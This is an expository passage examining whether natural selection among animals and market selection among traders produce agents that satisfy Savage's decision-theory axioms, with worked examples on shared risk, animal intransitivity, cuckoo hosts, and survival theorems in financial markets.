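Natural selection can repair a weakness without the agent wanting the repair or proving that it is safe. If a bird's relatives have slightly different dispositions that lead them to waste less energy and raise more young, the bird's own dispositions will become rarer. Omohundro used the bird at the car bumper to argue that evolution pushes animals to be rational "only in the situations that actually occur". He said the same of people, whose irrational behaviour he thought always occurs in situations that were uncommon while humans were evolving.

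If he is right, animals should choose coherently when they face the kinds of choices their ancestors faced, and their remaining flaws should be ones that rarely harmed their ancestors.

### Deriving Savage's axioms from fitness

William Cooper argued that selection produces coherence. He published a derivation of Savage's axioms from evolutionary theory in 1987. His later book chapter, *The Evolutionary Derivation of Inductive Logic (Part I)* (Cooper 2001), presents a theorem that organisms with evolutionarily stable choice strategies conform to those axioms. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can spread once nearly the whole population follows it.

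The sure-thing principle, one of Savage's axioms and a relative of independence, requires that a choice between two acts depend only on the circumstances in which their results differ. Suppose a bird can nest on the ground, where foxes are the main danger, or in a bush, where hawks are. Suppose also that each bird's luck is separate from its neighbours'.

| Nest site | Fox comes (20%) | Hawk comes (30%) | Neither comes (50%) | Expected offspring |
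|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | 0 | 4 | 5 | 3.7 |
| Bush | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3.4 |

In a poorer wood, an undisturbed nest yields 4 young instead of 5, wherever it is. The expected numbers fall to 3.2 on the ground and 2.9 in a bush, but the ground is still better by 0.3 because the last column adds the same amount to both. A bird that nested on the ground in the rich wood and in a bush in the poor one would violate the sure-thing principle, and it would leave fewer offspring in the poor wood. If equal numbers of a ground-nesting lineage and a bush-nesting lineage started there, the ground nesters would outnumber the bush nesters by about 2.7 to 1 after ten generations.

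Cooper's proof, in the book's *Appendix*, assumes completeness. It gives an organism a choice function that picks one act from any set of acts, so the organism's choices are complete by definition. The theorem therefore does not apply to an agent like the owner of the Fabergé egg.

The derivation also takes the fittest strategy to be the one with the highest expected number of offspring, and the proof assumes one particular model of population growth. Cooper explored other models in *How evolutionary biology challenges the classical theory of rational choice* (1989) and reported that the best-adapted behaviour does not always conform to decision theory as people ordinarily apply it. For example, an organism may do well to bet on one event when it knows that another is more likely. He suggested that decision theory might need correcting.

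### When everyone has the same luck

An animal's expected number of offspring is a good guide to its type's spread only if individuals face risks independently. Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, showed that selection acts differently on risks that strike the whole population at once. A harsh winter is a shared risk of this kind, while the risk of a predator finding a nest is mostly independent.

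Suppose one type of animal gambles, with an equal chance of averaging 3 offspring or 0.3, and another type always leaves 1.1. If each gambler succeeds or fails independently, about half succeed in every generation and the type multiplies by its mean, 1.65. If they all succeed or fail together, the type multiplies by 3 in good generations and by 0.3 in bad ones. A good generation followed by a bad one multiplies it by 0.9, or about 0.95 per generation.

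| Type | Mean offspring | Typical growth per generation | 1,000 animals after ten typical generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamblers with separate luck | 1.65 | × 1.65 | 149,600 |
| Gamblers with shared luck | 1.65 | × 0.95 | 590 |
| Safe type | 1.10 | × 1.10 | 2,594 |

With shared luck, the average number of gamblers after ten generations is still 149,600, but rare runs of luck account for most of it. Ten good generations in a row, a 1 in 1,024 chance, would leave 59 million gamblers. The gamblers end up outnumbering the safe type in 38% of possible ten-generation histories and in only about 10% of hundred-generation ones.

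This preference for safety is coherent. An animal that takes a certain 1.1 offspring over a gamble with a mean of 1.65 is like the agent that kept its bus fare instead of betting on rain. In *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* (2011), the philosopher Okasha points out that if all luck is shared, an animal makes the best-adapted choices by maximising expected utility, with utility equal to the logarithm of its number of offspring. By that measure, the gamble has an expected utility of −0.05 and the safe option has 0.10. If all luck is separate, utility should equal the number of offspring, and the animal satisfies the axioms in both cases.

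Difficulties arise when an animal faces both kinds of risk. Okasha describes an example of Robson's with two gambles. In the first, everyone in the population leaves 9 offspring or everyone leaves 1, with equal chance. In the second, each individual separately has an equal chance of leaving 8.5 or 1. An individual that cares only about how many offspring it has should take the first gamble, which has the same chance of success and a bigger prize. But a type that takes the first gamble multiplies by 3 in a typical generation, the square root of 9 × 1, while a type that takes the second multiplies by 4.75, the average of 8.5 and 1. Selection therefore favours animals that take the second gamble, even though it looks worse to the individual.

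Evolution can also favour animals that choose at random, as Okasha notes. Suppose that in each generation 60% of a lineage makes a safe choice that multiplies their numbers by 1.1. The other 40% take a gamble that multiplies theirs by 3 or 0.3 with equal odds, and they all win or lose together. The whole lineage then multiplies by 1.86 in good generations and 0.78 in bad ones, which gives a typical growth factor of about 1.20 per generation. This beats the 1.1 of a lineage that always plays safe, even though a lineage that always gambled would decline. An expected utility maximiser has no reason to choose at random unless it considers the two options equally good.

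Okasha reports that the economist Philip Curry used results by the biologists Alan Grafen and John McNamara to work out a way to restore coherence. The animal's utility should depend on how many offspring it has relative to the population average. One more offspring then counts for more in a bad year, when others leave few. In a population where 40% gamble, an animal that gambles can expect 3/1.86 = 1.61 times the average in a good year and 0.3/0.78 = 0.38 times in a bad one, for a mean of 1.00. An animal that plays safe can expect 0.59 times the average in a good year and 1.41 times in a bad one, which also gives a mean of 1.00. The two options are equally good by this standard, so choosing between them at random is coherent.

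Whether Robson's animals are incoherent therefore depends on what we take them to want. The gamble they accept is dominated if they want as many offspring as possible, but not if they want a larger share of the next generation. Okasha doubts that selection could produce many animals that want a larger share, because they would have to track how well others were breeding. He thinks it more likely that animals care about their own offspring, or about food and sex, and that selection has given them dispositions that break the axioms. In experiments, rats violate the independence axiom in broadly the same way as people, but this doesn't show that shared risks are the cause.

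Such an animal would also be hard to exploit. A trader could profit from its preference for the second gamble only by offering it choices between shared and separate risks to the animal's offspring, and no trader in nature does that.

### Circular choices in the laboratory

Experimenters have looked for incoherence more directly by offering animals options in pairs. In 1994 the biologist Sharoni Shafir gave honeybees a choice between artificial flowers that differed in depth and nectar content. Some bees had circular preferences, because they preferred the shallower flower when the two were similar in depth and reward but the richer one when they differed more.

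Thomas Waite reported a similar pattern in gray jays in 2001. The jays could take one raisin a short way down a mesh tunnel, two raisins further down, or three further still. They preferred one raisin to two and two to three, but did not prefer one to three. A jay would show a full cycle of preferences if it took the nearer food unless the farther food had at least two more raisins. It would then choose one over two, two over three, and three over one. Each choice is sensible on its own, since an extra raisin may not be worth a longer walk into a confined space, but the weight the jay gives to distance and food changes with the options it is comparing.

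Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, asked whether such effects need a brain by testing a slime mould, *Physarum polycephalum*, a single cell that spreads over its food. National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* describes a choice between a 3% oatmeal mixture in the dark and a 5% mixture under bright light, which harms the organism. The slime mould's preferences did not run in a circle. But Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* reports that when the experimenters added a third, worse food, starved slime moulds chose the better of the original two much more often. An agent that gave each food a fixed value would not rank two foods differently when offered a third that it liked less than both.

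According to *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on the species, slime moulds consistently choose the better of two options that differ in only one respect, such as temperature or food concentration. Their choices become less consistent when an option is better in one respect and worse in another. The same was true of the bees and jays. Foragers commonly face such trade-offs, since richer food is often farther away or more exposed. Omohundro's claim can accommodate these findings only if circular preferences do little harm in the wild.

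They probably do little harm. A jay would lose something by its circular preferences only if it swapped one raisin for three, three for two and two for one, giving something up each time around. Jays don't meet anyone who offers such swaps. A jay that finds two foods, eats one and flies on will make a slightly poor choice at worst. But none of these experiments measured that loss, or compared animals whose ancestors often faced such choices with animals whose ancestors rarely did, so they don't test Omohundro's explanation.

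Selection should have closely shaped how animals choose mates. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) used females from ten inbred lines of fruit flies, each made up of genetically identical individuals. They put each male with two females from different lines and watched for up to two hours to see which female he mated with. They tested all 45 pairs of lines, with 10 to 20 males per pair in each experiment.

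Ten lines can form 120 sets of three, and the majority choices were transitive in 114 of them (95%). If a coin toss had decided each pairing, we would expect only 90. A repeat also gave 95%, and males from an unrelated strain reached 99%. Males in the dark and blind males reached 100%, since they could still rely on smell and taste.

The result is strong evidence of a shared ranking among the lines but much weaker evidence about individual males. Each male chose only once, so no male could show circular preferences, and the majority choices would not have revealed a minority that had them. Arbuthnott and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured group preferences, but thought the agreement between unrelated strains made a distortion unlikely.

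Their evidence that the choices were adaptive is weaker. Males tended to mate with females that produced more offspring, but the correlation was significant only after the researchers excluded one very fertile but unattractive line. Some females also accepted males more quickly than others, which affected the results. When the researchers corrected for this, the remaining preferences were still 88% transitive but did not correlate with the number of offspring.

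Dechaume-Moncharmont, Freychet and colleagues (2013), in *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, tested individual fish by giving 40 females a series of choices between pairs of males of different sizes. Of these females, 36 (90%) chose transitively, but about 30 would have done so by chance, because three random choices produce a transitive ranking three times out of four. Better evidence that the fish had a real ranking is that their preferences were stronger between the most and least attractive males than between males next to each other in the ranking.

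The worm *C. elegans*, which has only a few hundred neurons, can make intransitive choices, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* traces these choices to single sensory neurons, where one option alters the response to another. The inconsistency therefore arises before anything like a decision. A worm could avoid it by sensing each option through a separate neuron, but it has few neurons to spare.

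### Hunger, danger and tomorrow's food

Some circular choices are not mistakes. An animal's reserves affect how much it gains from a meal, so it may sensibly rank the same foods differently at different times. Suppose food A provides 3 units in the open, food B provides 2 units at the edge of a wood, and food C provides 1 unit under cover. The danger is equivalent to losing 4 points of fitness in the open, 2 at the edge, and none under cover. A unit of food is worth 3 points to a hungry animal and 1 to a well-fed one.

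| Food | Worth to a hungry animal | Worth to a well-fed animal |
|---|---|---|
| A: 3 units in the open | 9 − 4 = 5 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| B: 2 units at the edge | 6 − 2 = 4 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| C: 1 unit under cover | 3 − 0 = 3 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

If an experimenter gives a hungry animal a choice between A and B, then between B and C, it picks A and then B. If the choice between A and C comes after the animal has eaten, it picks C. The records will show A over B, B over C and C over A, although the animal made the best choice each time.

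Experiments can easily make animals look irrational by accidentally changing how hungry they are. Experimenters can explain options to a person, but an animal has to learn them by trying each one many times. An animal trained with a poor option may therefore eat less and become hungrier than one trained without it. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* reports experiments in which adding a poor option changed starlings' choices when it also changed their energy reserves, but not when the experimenters kept those reserves the same. This may explain at least some published cases of animal irrationality.

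An animal's choice can also depend on what it expects to find later. Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer showed in 2007 that a forager maximising its fitness can choose intransitively, because an option it does not take now may protect it against a run of bad luck later. Suppose a bird feeds once in the morning and once in the afternoon, and needs 2 units of food to survive the night. In the morning it can try for insects, which yield 5 units or nothing with equal chance. It can instead eat berries, which yield 2 units for certain but will be gone by noon. If there is no other food that day, it should take the berries. If there are also seeds, which yield 2 units and will still be there in the afternoon, it should try for insects. The seeds reverse its choice between insects and berries, even though it doesn't eat them in the morning.

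In 2014 McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Houston extended the argument to animals that gather food as fast as they can. The options in front of an animal may indicate what it will find next, and a good option that has disappeared may soon return. An animal that allows for this can violate transitivity, or switch its choice when a worse option appears, without gathering less food.

These animals are coherent once we describe their options fully. "Insects, with seeds in reserve" is a different option from "insects, with nothing in reserve". A trader could not take anything from such an animal by offering it real choices of this kind, but could by offering false ones. For example, if an experimenter removes the seeds at noon, a bird that relied on them will starve half the time.

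*Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015) describes an experiment that created a mismatch like this with starlings. The birds chose between options that led to food with different probabilities after a delay. With one option, the bird learned soon after choosing whether food was coming, but it could not use the information. Starlings strongly preferred that option, even when it led to food less often.

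The preference makes sense for a hunter that can abandon a failed chase. Suppose a full chase takes 10 minutes. If the hunter pursues prey that it catches 75% of the time, but learns the result only at the end, it makes 4.5 catches an hour. If it pursues prey that it catches only 50% of the time, but knows after one minute when it has failed and can give up then, its average chase takes 5.5 minutes and it makes about 5.5 catches an hour. In the laboratory, the starlings had to wait out the delay whatever they had learned, so the same preference lost them food. Having to wait would reduce the hunter in this example to 3 catches an hour.

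### Beetles and beer bottles

Animals also encounter new environments outside the laboratory. In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male jewel beetles in Western Australia trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The females are large, brown and covered in small dimples. The bottles were larger, a similar shiny brown, and had a band of small bumps near the base. Males stayed on the bottles in the hot sun, and Gwynne and Rentz saw ants attacking one male as he kept trying to mate.

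Biologists call this an evolutionary trap, in which an animal relies on a cue that used to lead to a good result and no longer does. Nothing in the beetles' past would have favoured an upper limit on the size of a mate. As long as every large, shiny, brown, bumpy object was a female, a male that approached the largest one did well. The flaw caused no loss until people brought the bottles, so selection did not remove it.

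The beetles fit Omohundro's claim better than the jays do, since we know what changed and what harm it did. But like the bird at the bumper, they have a hidden weakness without being incoherent, because they can't tell a bottle from a female.

Now that the bottles exist, selection should favour males that ignore them, but this trait may take a long time to spread. Suppose that one male in 10,000 has an aversion to bottles that his sons inherit, and that males with the aversion leave 10% more sons than the rest. The ratio of males with the aversion to males without it then grows by 10% each generation, and half of all males have it after about 97 generations. If the advantage is only 1%, this takes about 930 generations. If no male has the aversion to begin with, it can't spread until a suitable mutation appears.

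### Birds that raise cuckoos

Small birds in Europe have lost their young to cuckoos for far longer than beetles have encountered bottles. A female common cuckoo removes one egg from another species' nest and lays her own in its place. The cuckoo chick usually hatches first and pushes the remaining eggs or chicks out of the nest. Its foster parents then feed it for weeks, even after it is much larger than they are. They lose a whole brood to a real opponent that exploits the same weakness year after year.

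This is a harder case for Omohundro's claim, because hosts do encounter cuckoos and evolution still hasn't removed the weakness. As with the beetles, the hosts may not have had enough time to evolve a defence. Or the defence might do more harm than the cuckoos do, because a host that throws out strange eggs will sometimes throw out its own.

Suppose a host lays 4 eggs. If it accepts every egg, it raises 4 young when no cuckoo lays in its nest and none when one does. If it rejects strange eggs, it removes the cuckoo's egg and raises its own remaining 3. But in nests without a cuckoo egg, it mistakenly throws out one of its own 30% of the time.

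| Nests with a cuckoo egg | Young raised by a host that accepts | Young raised by a host that rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.00 | 3.70 |
| 5% | 3.80 | 3.67 |
| 9.1% | 3.64 | 3.64 |
| 20% | 3.20 | 3.56 |

Rejecting cuckoo eggs benefits hosts only if cuckoos use more than about one nest in eleven. Below that rate, selection favours hosts that accept the eggs, even though some of them lose all their young. This is Omohundro's condition for repair, measured in offspring instead of resources. Cuckoos affect both the gains and the losses from rejection, because hosts make more mistakes when cuckoo eggs look more like their own.

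The two explanations lead to different predictions. If mistakes are the problem, hosts should reject eggs more readily when they have reason to suspect a cuckoo. In the 1980s Nicholas Davies and Michael Brooke put model cuckoo eggs in the nests of reed warblers, and the warblers were more likely to reject them if they had also seen a stuffed cuckoo at the nest. If the warblers had not yet evolved any defence, seeing the cuckoo would have made no difference.

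Dunnocks look more like a case of lag. The cuckoo eggs laid in their nests look nothing like their own plain blue ones, and in the same series of experiments dunnocks accepted model eggs of different colours. A bird that could tell blue from speckled brown would make few mistakes, so rejecting foreign eggs should carry little risk.

If cuckoos use one dunnock nest in 50 and rejection never goes wrong, a host that rejects cuckoo eggs raises 3.98 young for every 3.92 raised by one that accepts them. With one generation a year, birds that reject would take about 600 years to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. In the 1380s, more than 600 years ago, Chaucer called the cuckoo the murderer of the hedge sparrow, an old name for the dunnock. So lag is possible only if the right mutation was very rare or missing for much of that time.

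Some hosts have responded faster where cuckoos were more common. In central Japan, cuckoos began laying in the nests of azure-winged magpies during the twentieth century, and within a few decades many magpies were rejecting their eggs. Magpies rejected eggs more often where cuckoos had been laying in their nests longer. Learning may account for part of this, but we would expect the same pattern if host defenses evolve with a lag.

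Reed warblers reject some eggs, yet they will feed a huge cuckoo chick. Neither the harm from mistaken egg rejection nor the time needed to evolve egg rejection explains this. Arnon Lotem suggested in 1993 that learning to recognise chicks would be a bad defence. A bird can learn what its own eggs look like from its first clutch, because most of the eggs are its own even if a cuckoo has visited. But a cuckoo chick soon has the nest to itself, so a young host that learned from a first brood of one cuckoo would reject its own chicks for the rest of its life. A host that learned correctly would save only the weeks of feeding, because its own brood would already be dead by the time it recognised a cuckoo chick. Australia's superb fairy-wrens do abandon some cuckoo chicks, so a defence at this stage is possible, but it is rare among the hosts of cuckoos that kill the whole brood.

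Rejection can also provoke retaliation. In Spain, great spotted cuckoos often return to destroy the nests of magpies that have thrown out their eggs. Cuckoo chicks of this species don't push the magpie's young out of the nest, so a magpie that accepts the egg may still raise some of its own. Like the responder that refused low offers, a cuckoo disposed to do damage at a loss to itself changes which action is best for the other side.

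Richard Dawkins and John Krebs pointed out in 1979 that selection may also act more strongly on an exploiter than on its victims. Every cuckoo alive today descends only from cuckoos that fooled a host, while most reed warblers descend from birds that seldom had a cuckoo in the nest. A female cuckoo whose eggs never fool a host leaves no young, but a warbler that raises a cuckoo one summer may raise its own brood the next.

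## Whether markets ruin irrational traders

Trade can remove a weakness without anyone noticing it, much as natural selection can. A trader who makes bad bets loses money to whoever takes the other side, and so has less to bet with next time. If this goes on long enough, the people who own most of the wealth should behave like expected utility maximisers, even if they don't know the theory. Economists call this the market selection hypothesis.

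### Profits without plans

The hypothesis began as a defence of the assumption that firms maximise profit. Critics had objected that managers don't have the information to do so. The economist Armen Alchian replied in 1950 that profitable firms survive and loss-making firms disappear, whatever reasoning or luck produced their results (Blume and Easley, 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). In 1953 Milton Friedman concluded that economists could assume that firms maximise returns, because a firm that doesn't will lose resources unless someone outside keeps supplying them.

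Alchian claimed less than Friedman did. He compared competition to a race in which the fastest runner wins even if they all loaf. A firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, so if no firm maximises profit, competition can't select one that does.

Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that a market can also look rational when nobody in it is. Suppose that each of 1,000 households has 100 to spend on bread and wine and divides the money at random. The average household spends 50 on bread, so together they buy about 50,000 loaves at a price of 1 and about 25,000 at a price of 2. Demand falls when the price rises, as textbooks predict, although no household considered the price. This pattern is therefore poor evidence that competition has removed irrational buyers.

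A firm can even fail because it maximises the value of its dividends. In 1999 Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner studied firms that have uncertain profits and maximise the expected discounted value of their dividends. Such a firm keeps a limited reserve and pays out everything above it. A long enough run of losses will use up any fixed reserve, so the firm is almost certain to fail eventually. Firms that hold back more money have a chance of lasting forever. If new firms follow varied enough policies, nearly all the survivors will eventually be firms that did not maximise.

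### The survival theorem

Financial markets offer the hypothesis a better chance, because wealth passes directly from people who bet badly to people who bet well. Two proofs give it precise support: Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, and Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*. The traders in these models live forever and maximise expected utility, with later consumption discounted by a factor β per round. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, set out the other main assumptions:

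- Markets are complete. For every possible outcome of the next round, traders can buy and sell a ticket that pays only if that outcome occurs, so they can bet on anything they disagree about.
- Total wealth is bounded. The amount of goods to share out in each round stays between two fixed limits.
- Traders value a little extra consumption more and more, without limit, as their consumption approaches zero. They therefore never risk having nothing.

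Suppose either A or B happens in every round, and the true chance of A is 0.6. Ada believes this chance is 0.6, and Ben believes it is 0.5. Both have logarithmic utility from consumption and the same discount factor β, so each consumes a fraction 1 − β of their wealth in every round and spends the rest on tickets, divided according to their beliefs. Ada puts 60% of her investment into A tickets and 40% into B tickets, and Ben splits his equally.

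The price of an A ticket is then the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. If they start with equal wealth, the price is 0.55. Whenever A happens, Ben's wealth relative to Ada's is multiplied by 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. Whenever B happens, it is multiplied by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. B happens less often, so Ben loses ground on average. The average change in the logarithm of his relative wealth is

0.6 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.4 × ln(0.5/0.4) = −0.020,

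which means that it halves about every 34 rounds. The table shows what happens if A occurs in exactly 60% of rounds.

| Rounds | Ben's wealth relative to Ada's | Ben's share of all wealth | Price of an A ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.550 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 45% | 0.555 |
| 50 | 0.37 | 27% | 0.573 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 12% | 0.588 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 2% | 0.598 |

Luck can delay this for a long time. After 100 rounds, Ben still has about an 18% chance of being the richer of the two. Ben's relative wealth typically halves in about a month if a round is a day, but in a generation if a round is a year.

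The 0.020 is the relative entropy of the truth with respect to Ben's belief, which measures how far the belief is from the truth. For a true chance p and a belief q, it equals p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is zero only when q equals p. A trader's survival index is the logarithm of the discount factor minus this relative entropy. Blume and Easley proved that any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning that the trader's consumption shrinks toward zero.

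Patience can therefore make up for error. If Ada's discount factor is 0.95, Ben needs one of about 0.969 to match her index. He then consumes only 3% of his wealth each round while she consumes 5%, which offsets his betting losses. If he is even more patient, Ada's share of the wealth shrinks toward zero, even though her beliefs are correct, and the price of an A ticket settles at 0.50.

### Why attitudes to risk drop out

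The result does not depend on logarithmic utility. When markets are complete, people trade until nobody can gain without someone else losing. By then, each trader has given up consumption in the futures they think unlikely in return for more in the futures they think likely. For example, Ada gave one particular series of ten rounds, in which A happens six times, a probability of 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴ = 0.00119, while Ben gave it 0.5¹⁰ = 0.00098. Ben therefore had less reason to buy consumption in that future. If it happens, the ratio of what an extra unit of consumption is worth to Ben to what it is worth to Ada will be 1.22 times the ratio at the start.

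By the law of large numbers, A's frequency approaches 60%, so the gap keeps growing. After 100 typical rounds the factor is 7.5, and after 500 it is more than 20,000. Because total consumption has an upper limit, the value of an extra unit to Ada can't fall toward zero. Its value to Ben must therefore rise without limit, which can happen only if he has almost nothing left to consume. A more cautious Ben would bet less and lose more slowly, but he would still end up with almost nothing.

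Wealth moves between traders exactly as credence moves between hypotheses under Bayes' rule. If a single agent starts with equal credence in a chance of 0.5 and a chance of 0.6, then after 100 typical rounds its credence in 0.5 will be 12%, the same as Ben's share of the wealth. Blume and Easley describe the market as a Bayesian learner for this reason. For the same reason, an agent learning the odds from experience learns no faster than a market that ruins traders whose beliefs are wrong.

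The theorem also covers traders who learn. With equal discount factors, traders who learn the true probabilities drive out those who never do. Among Bayesian traders whose starting beliefs allow for the truth, those with fewer unknowns to estimate drive out the rest. This effect is weak. With logarithmic utility, each extra unknown makes a trader's relative wealth shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so it would take about 10,000 rounds to fall to 1%.

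If no trader's beliefs are correct, selection can make prices less accurate. Suppose that Ben, who puts the probability of A at 0.5, trades with Cora, who puts it at 0.7. When their wealth is equal, their errors cancel and an A ticket trades at the correct price of 0.60. But Ben's belief is slightly closer to the truth by relative entropy, so Cora's wealth relative to Ben's halves about every 280 rounds and the price drifts to 0.50. Massari's *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the general point that a market which selects the single most accurate trader loses any accuracy it gained from opposite biases cancelling out.

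### When nobody can take the other side

Ben loses because Ada can bet against him. If markets are incomplete, she may be unable to, and his mistake may even make him richer.

In a 2008 example by Blume and Easley, two traders can invest in only one asset, which returns 2 units for every unit invested. One of them knows this, and the other wrongly expects 3. Both have preferences that lead them to save more when they expect a higher return, so the accurate trader saves 25% of her wealth in each round and the optimist saves 37.5%. They earn the same return on their savings, so the optimist's wealth grows by half in each round relative to the accurate trader's. After ten rounds, the accurate trader's share of their combined wealth has fallen from 50% to less than 2%.

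She has made no mistake, since saving more would have meant giving up consumption she valued more highly. If someone introduced a ticket that paid out only when the return was 3, the optimist would want to buy it. She could then sell it to him, and he would lose the price every time. Blume and Easley concede that the example is contrived. But no real market offers a ticket on every future event, so some mistakes will always be hard to bet against.

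### Betting too much

In 1990 and 1991 Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann proposed another way for irrational traders to survive. They studied noise traders, who act on worthless information. A noise trader who underestimates risk puts more money into risky assets than a rational trader does, and risky assets usually earn more on average because other investors want to be compensated for the risk.

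A simple bet shows why a higher average return may not be enough. Each round, an agent can stake any fraction of its wealth on a bet it has a 60% chance of winning. It doubles its stake if it wins and loses it otherwise. The agent's typical growth, meaning its growth if it wins exactly 60% of the time, is lower than its mean growth, as it was for the gambling animals that shared their luck.

| Share of wealth staked | Mean growth per round | Typical growth per round |
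|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 80% | 16% | −25% |
| 100% | 20% | −100% |

Expected wealth always rises with the stake, but typical growth is highest at a stake of 20%. Staking this amount is known as the Kelly rule, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956. An agent that stakes 80% will almost certainly end up with next to nothing, although its expected wealth grows by 16% a round.

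Blume and Easley object to two papers on noise traders, published in 1990 and 1991. The 1990 paper showed that noise traders can earn higher expected returns, but it fixed the number of noise traders in advance, so it could not show whether they survive. The 1991 paper argued that although almost every noise trader loses out, a lucky few grow rich enough to increase the whole group's share of wealth. According to Blume and Easley, this argument holds only with infinitely many traders. If a thousand people each keep staking 80% of their wealth, the lucky ones may keep the group's total rising for a while, but eventually all thousand will be close to ruin. The 1991 paper also assumed that noise traders do not affect prices. If they owned most of the market, their mistakes would move prices, and rational traders could profit from those mistakes.

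Even so, optimism can help a trader who would otherwise be too cautious. Economists measure caution with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher for more cautious people. A trader with a coefficient of 2 who knows that the chance of winning is 60% will stake only about 10% of her wealth. An equally cautious trader who believes the chance is 69% will stake 20%, which is the best stake for growth. The accurate trader's wealth relative to the optimist's then halves about every 140 rounds. Her choice is still correct by her own standards, because she prefers slower growth with smaller swings.

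The odds are fixed in that example, but in a market the optimist's bets would change them. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2004) found that the effect can persist when prices adjust. In the paper's model, total wealth can grow without limit and traders consume nothing until the final date. If both traders have a coefficient above 1, a moderate optimist survives and the accurate trader does not. Pessimists and extreme optimists still disappear. With a coefficient of 2 and economic growth that has a volatility of 15% a year, a moderate optimist is anyone who overestimates growth by less than 4.5 percentage points.

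The exception is much narrower when traders consume in every period. In *Market Selection*, Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009) studied complete markets with such traders, who differed only in their beliefs. They found that the more accurate trader wins if either total wealth or relative risk aversion has an upper limit, but may not win if both are unlimited.

### Prices that outlive the trader

In a 2004 paper, Kogan and colleagues showed that irrational traders can distort prices even when they have almost no wealth. This undercuts the main reason economists care about survival, which is that they expect prices to be right once the irrational traders are gone. In the paper's simplest example, a share will pay a dividend between 0 and 1, and its price relative to a safe bond is 0.50. The paper then adds a trader who spends nearly all of a tiny fortune on claims that pay out if the dividend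 is very low. The share's price falls to about 0.25, however small the fortune is.

When the dividend is very low, everybody is short of goods and would pay a great deal for a little more. A small purchase of claims on that outcome therefore raises their price sharply, which affects the value of everything that traders compare with them, including the share. In this way, a pessimist who keeps betting on disaster can still influence prices long after losing almost everything. Irrational traders may also survive without affecting prices, as Kogan and colleagues noted in connection with the 2006 version. As with Becker's households, we can't tell from a market's behaviour what kind of people are trading in it.

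### Separating risk from patience

The proofs of the survival theorem also assume the standard form of utility, in which one number determines both how much people dislike risk and how reluctant they are to move consumption from one year to another. Recursive preferences, which are common in financial economics, allow these two attitudes to vary independently. Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, showed that under these preferences, traders with wrong beliefs can survive alongside accurate ones or displace them altogether in a broad range of plausible settings.

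QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, an online lecture on this result, gives formulas for how fast each trader's wealth grows when that trader owns almost nothing. Suppose the economy has volatility of 10% a year, both traders have risk aversion of 2, and one overestimates growth by 2 percentage points. In the recursive case, suppose also that each trader saves the same share of their wealth whatever return they expect. The table shows, in percentage points a year, how much faster a nearly ruined trader's wealth grows than the other's.

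| | Optimist nearly ruined | Accurate trader nearly ruined |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from investments | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Difference from saving, standard preferences | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| Total, standard preferences | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| Difference from saving, recursive preferences | 0 | 0 |
| Total, recursive preferences | +0.5 | +0.5 |

When the accurate trader owns nearly everything, the risky asset earns 2 points a year more than the safe one. The optimist borrows to hold twice as much of it, relative to his wealth, as she does. This earns him an extra 2 points, but the larger swings reduce his typical growth by 1.5, so his wealth typically grows 0.5 points faster than hers. When the optimist owns nearly everything, his demand drives up the price of the risky asset until it earns no more than the safe one. The accurate trader then holds only the safe asset, and her wealth typically grows 0.5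 points faster than his because she avoids the swings.

Each trader's investments therefore do better when he is poor. Under standard preferences, the optimist still falls behind, because he expects to be rich and so saves less now. With recursive preferences, this difference in saving disappears in the example, and either trader recovers whenever he comes close to ruin.

In this example, both traders survive if the optimist overestimates growth by about 1.3 to 4 points. With a larger error the optimist vanishes, and with a smaller one the accurate trader does. In other settings, according to a 2013 draft of Borovička's paper, even a trader whose beliefs are arbitrarily far from the truth can survive alongside one whose beliefs are correct.

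### Coherence is not what the market rewards

Ben satisfies all of Savage's axioms, and so does every other trader in the theorems of Sandroni and of Blume and Easley. The theorems describe which of these coherent traders survive, and show that a coherent trader can lose everything by being wrong or impatient.

A coherent agent can also be ruined when its beliefs are exactly right. Suppose an agent's utility is the amount of money it has. It is then risk-neutral and will stake all its wealth on the bet with a 60% chance of winning, since this has the highest expected value. If it starts with 1 unit, it has a 0.6% chance of having 1,024 units after ten rounds and otherwise has nothing, so its expected wealth is 6.2. An agent that stakes 20% each time and wins six of the ten bets ends up with 1.22. By the risk-neutral agent's standards, its own plan is much better, and looking further ahead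 strengthens its preference for staking everything. The survival theorem excludes such agents by assuming that traders never risk having nothing.

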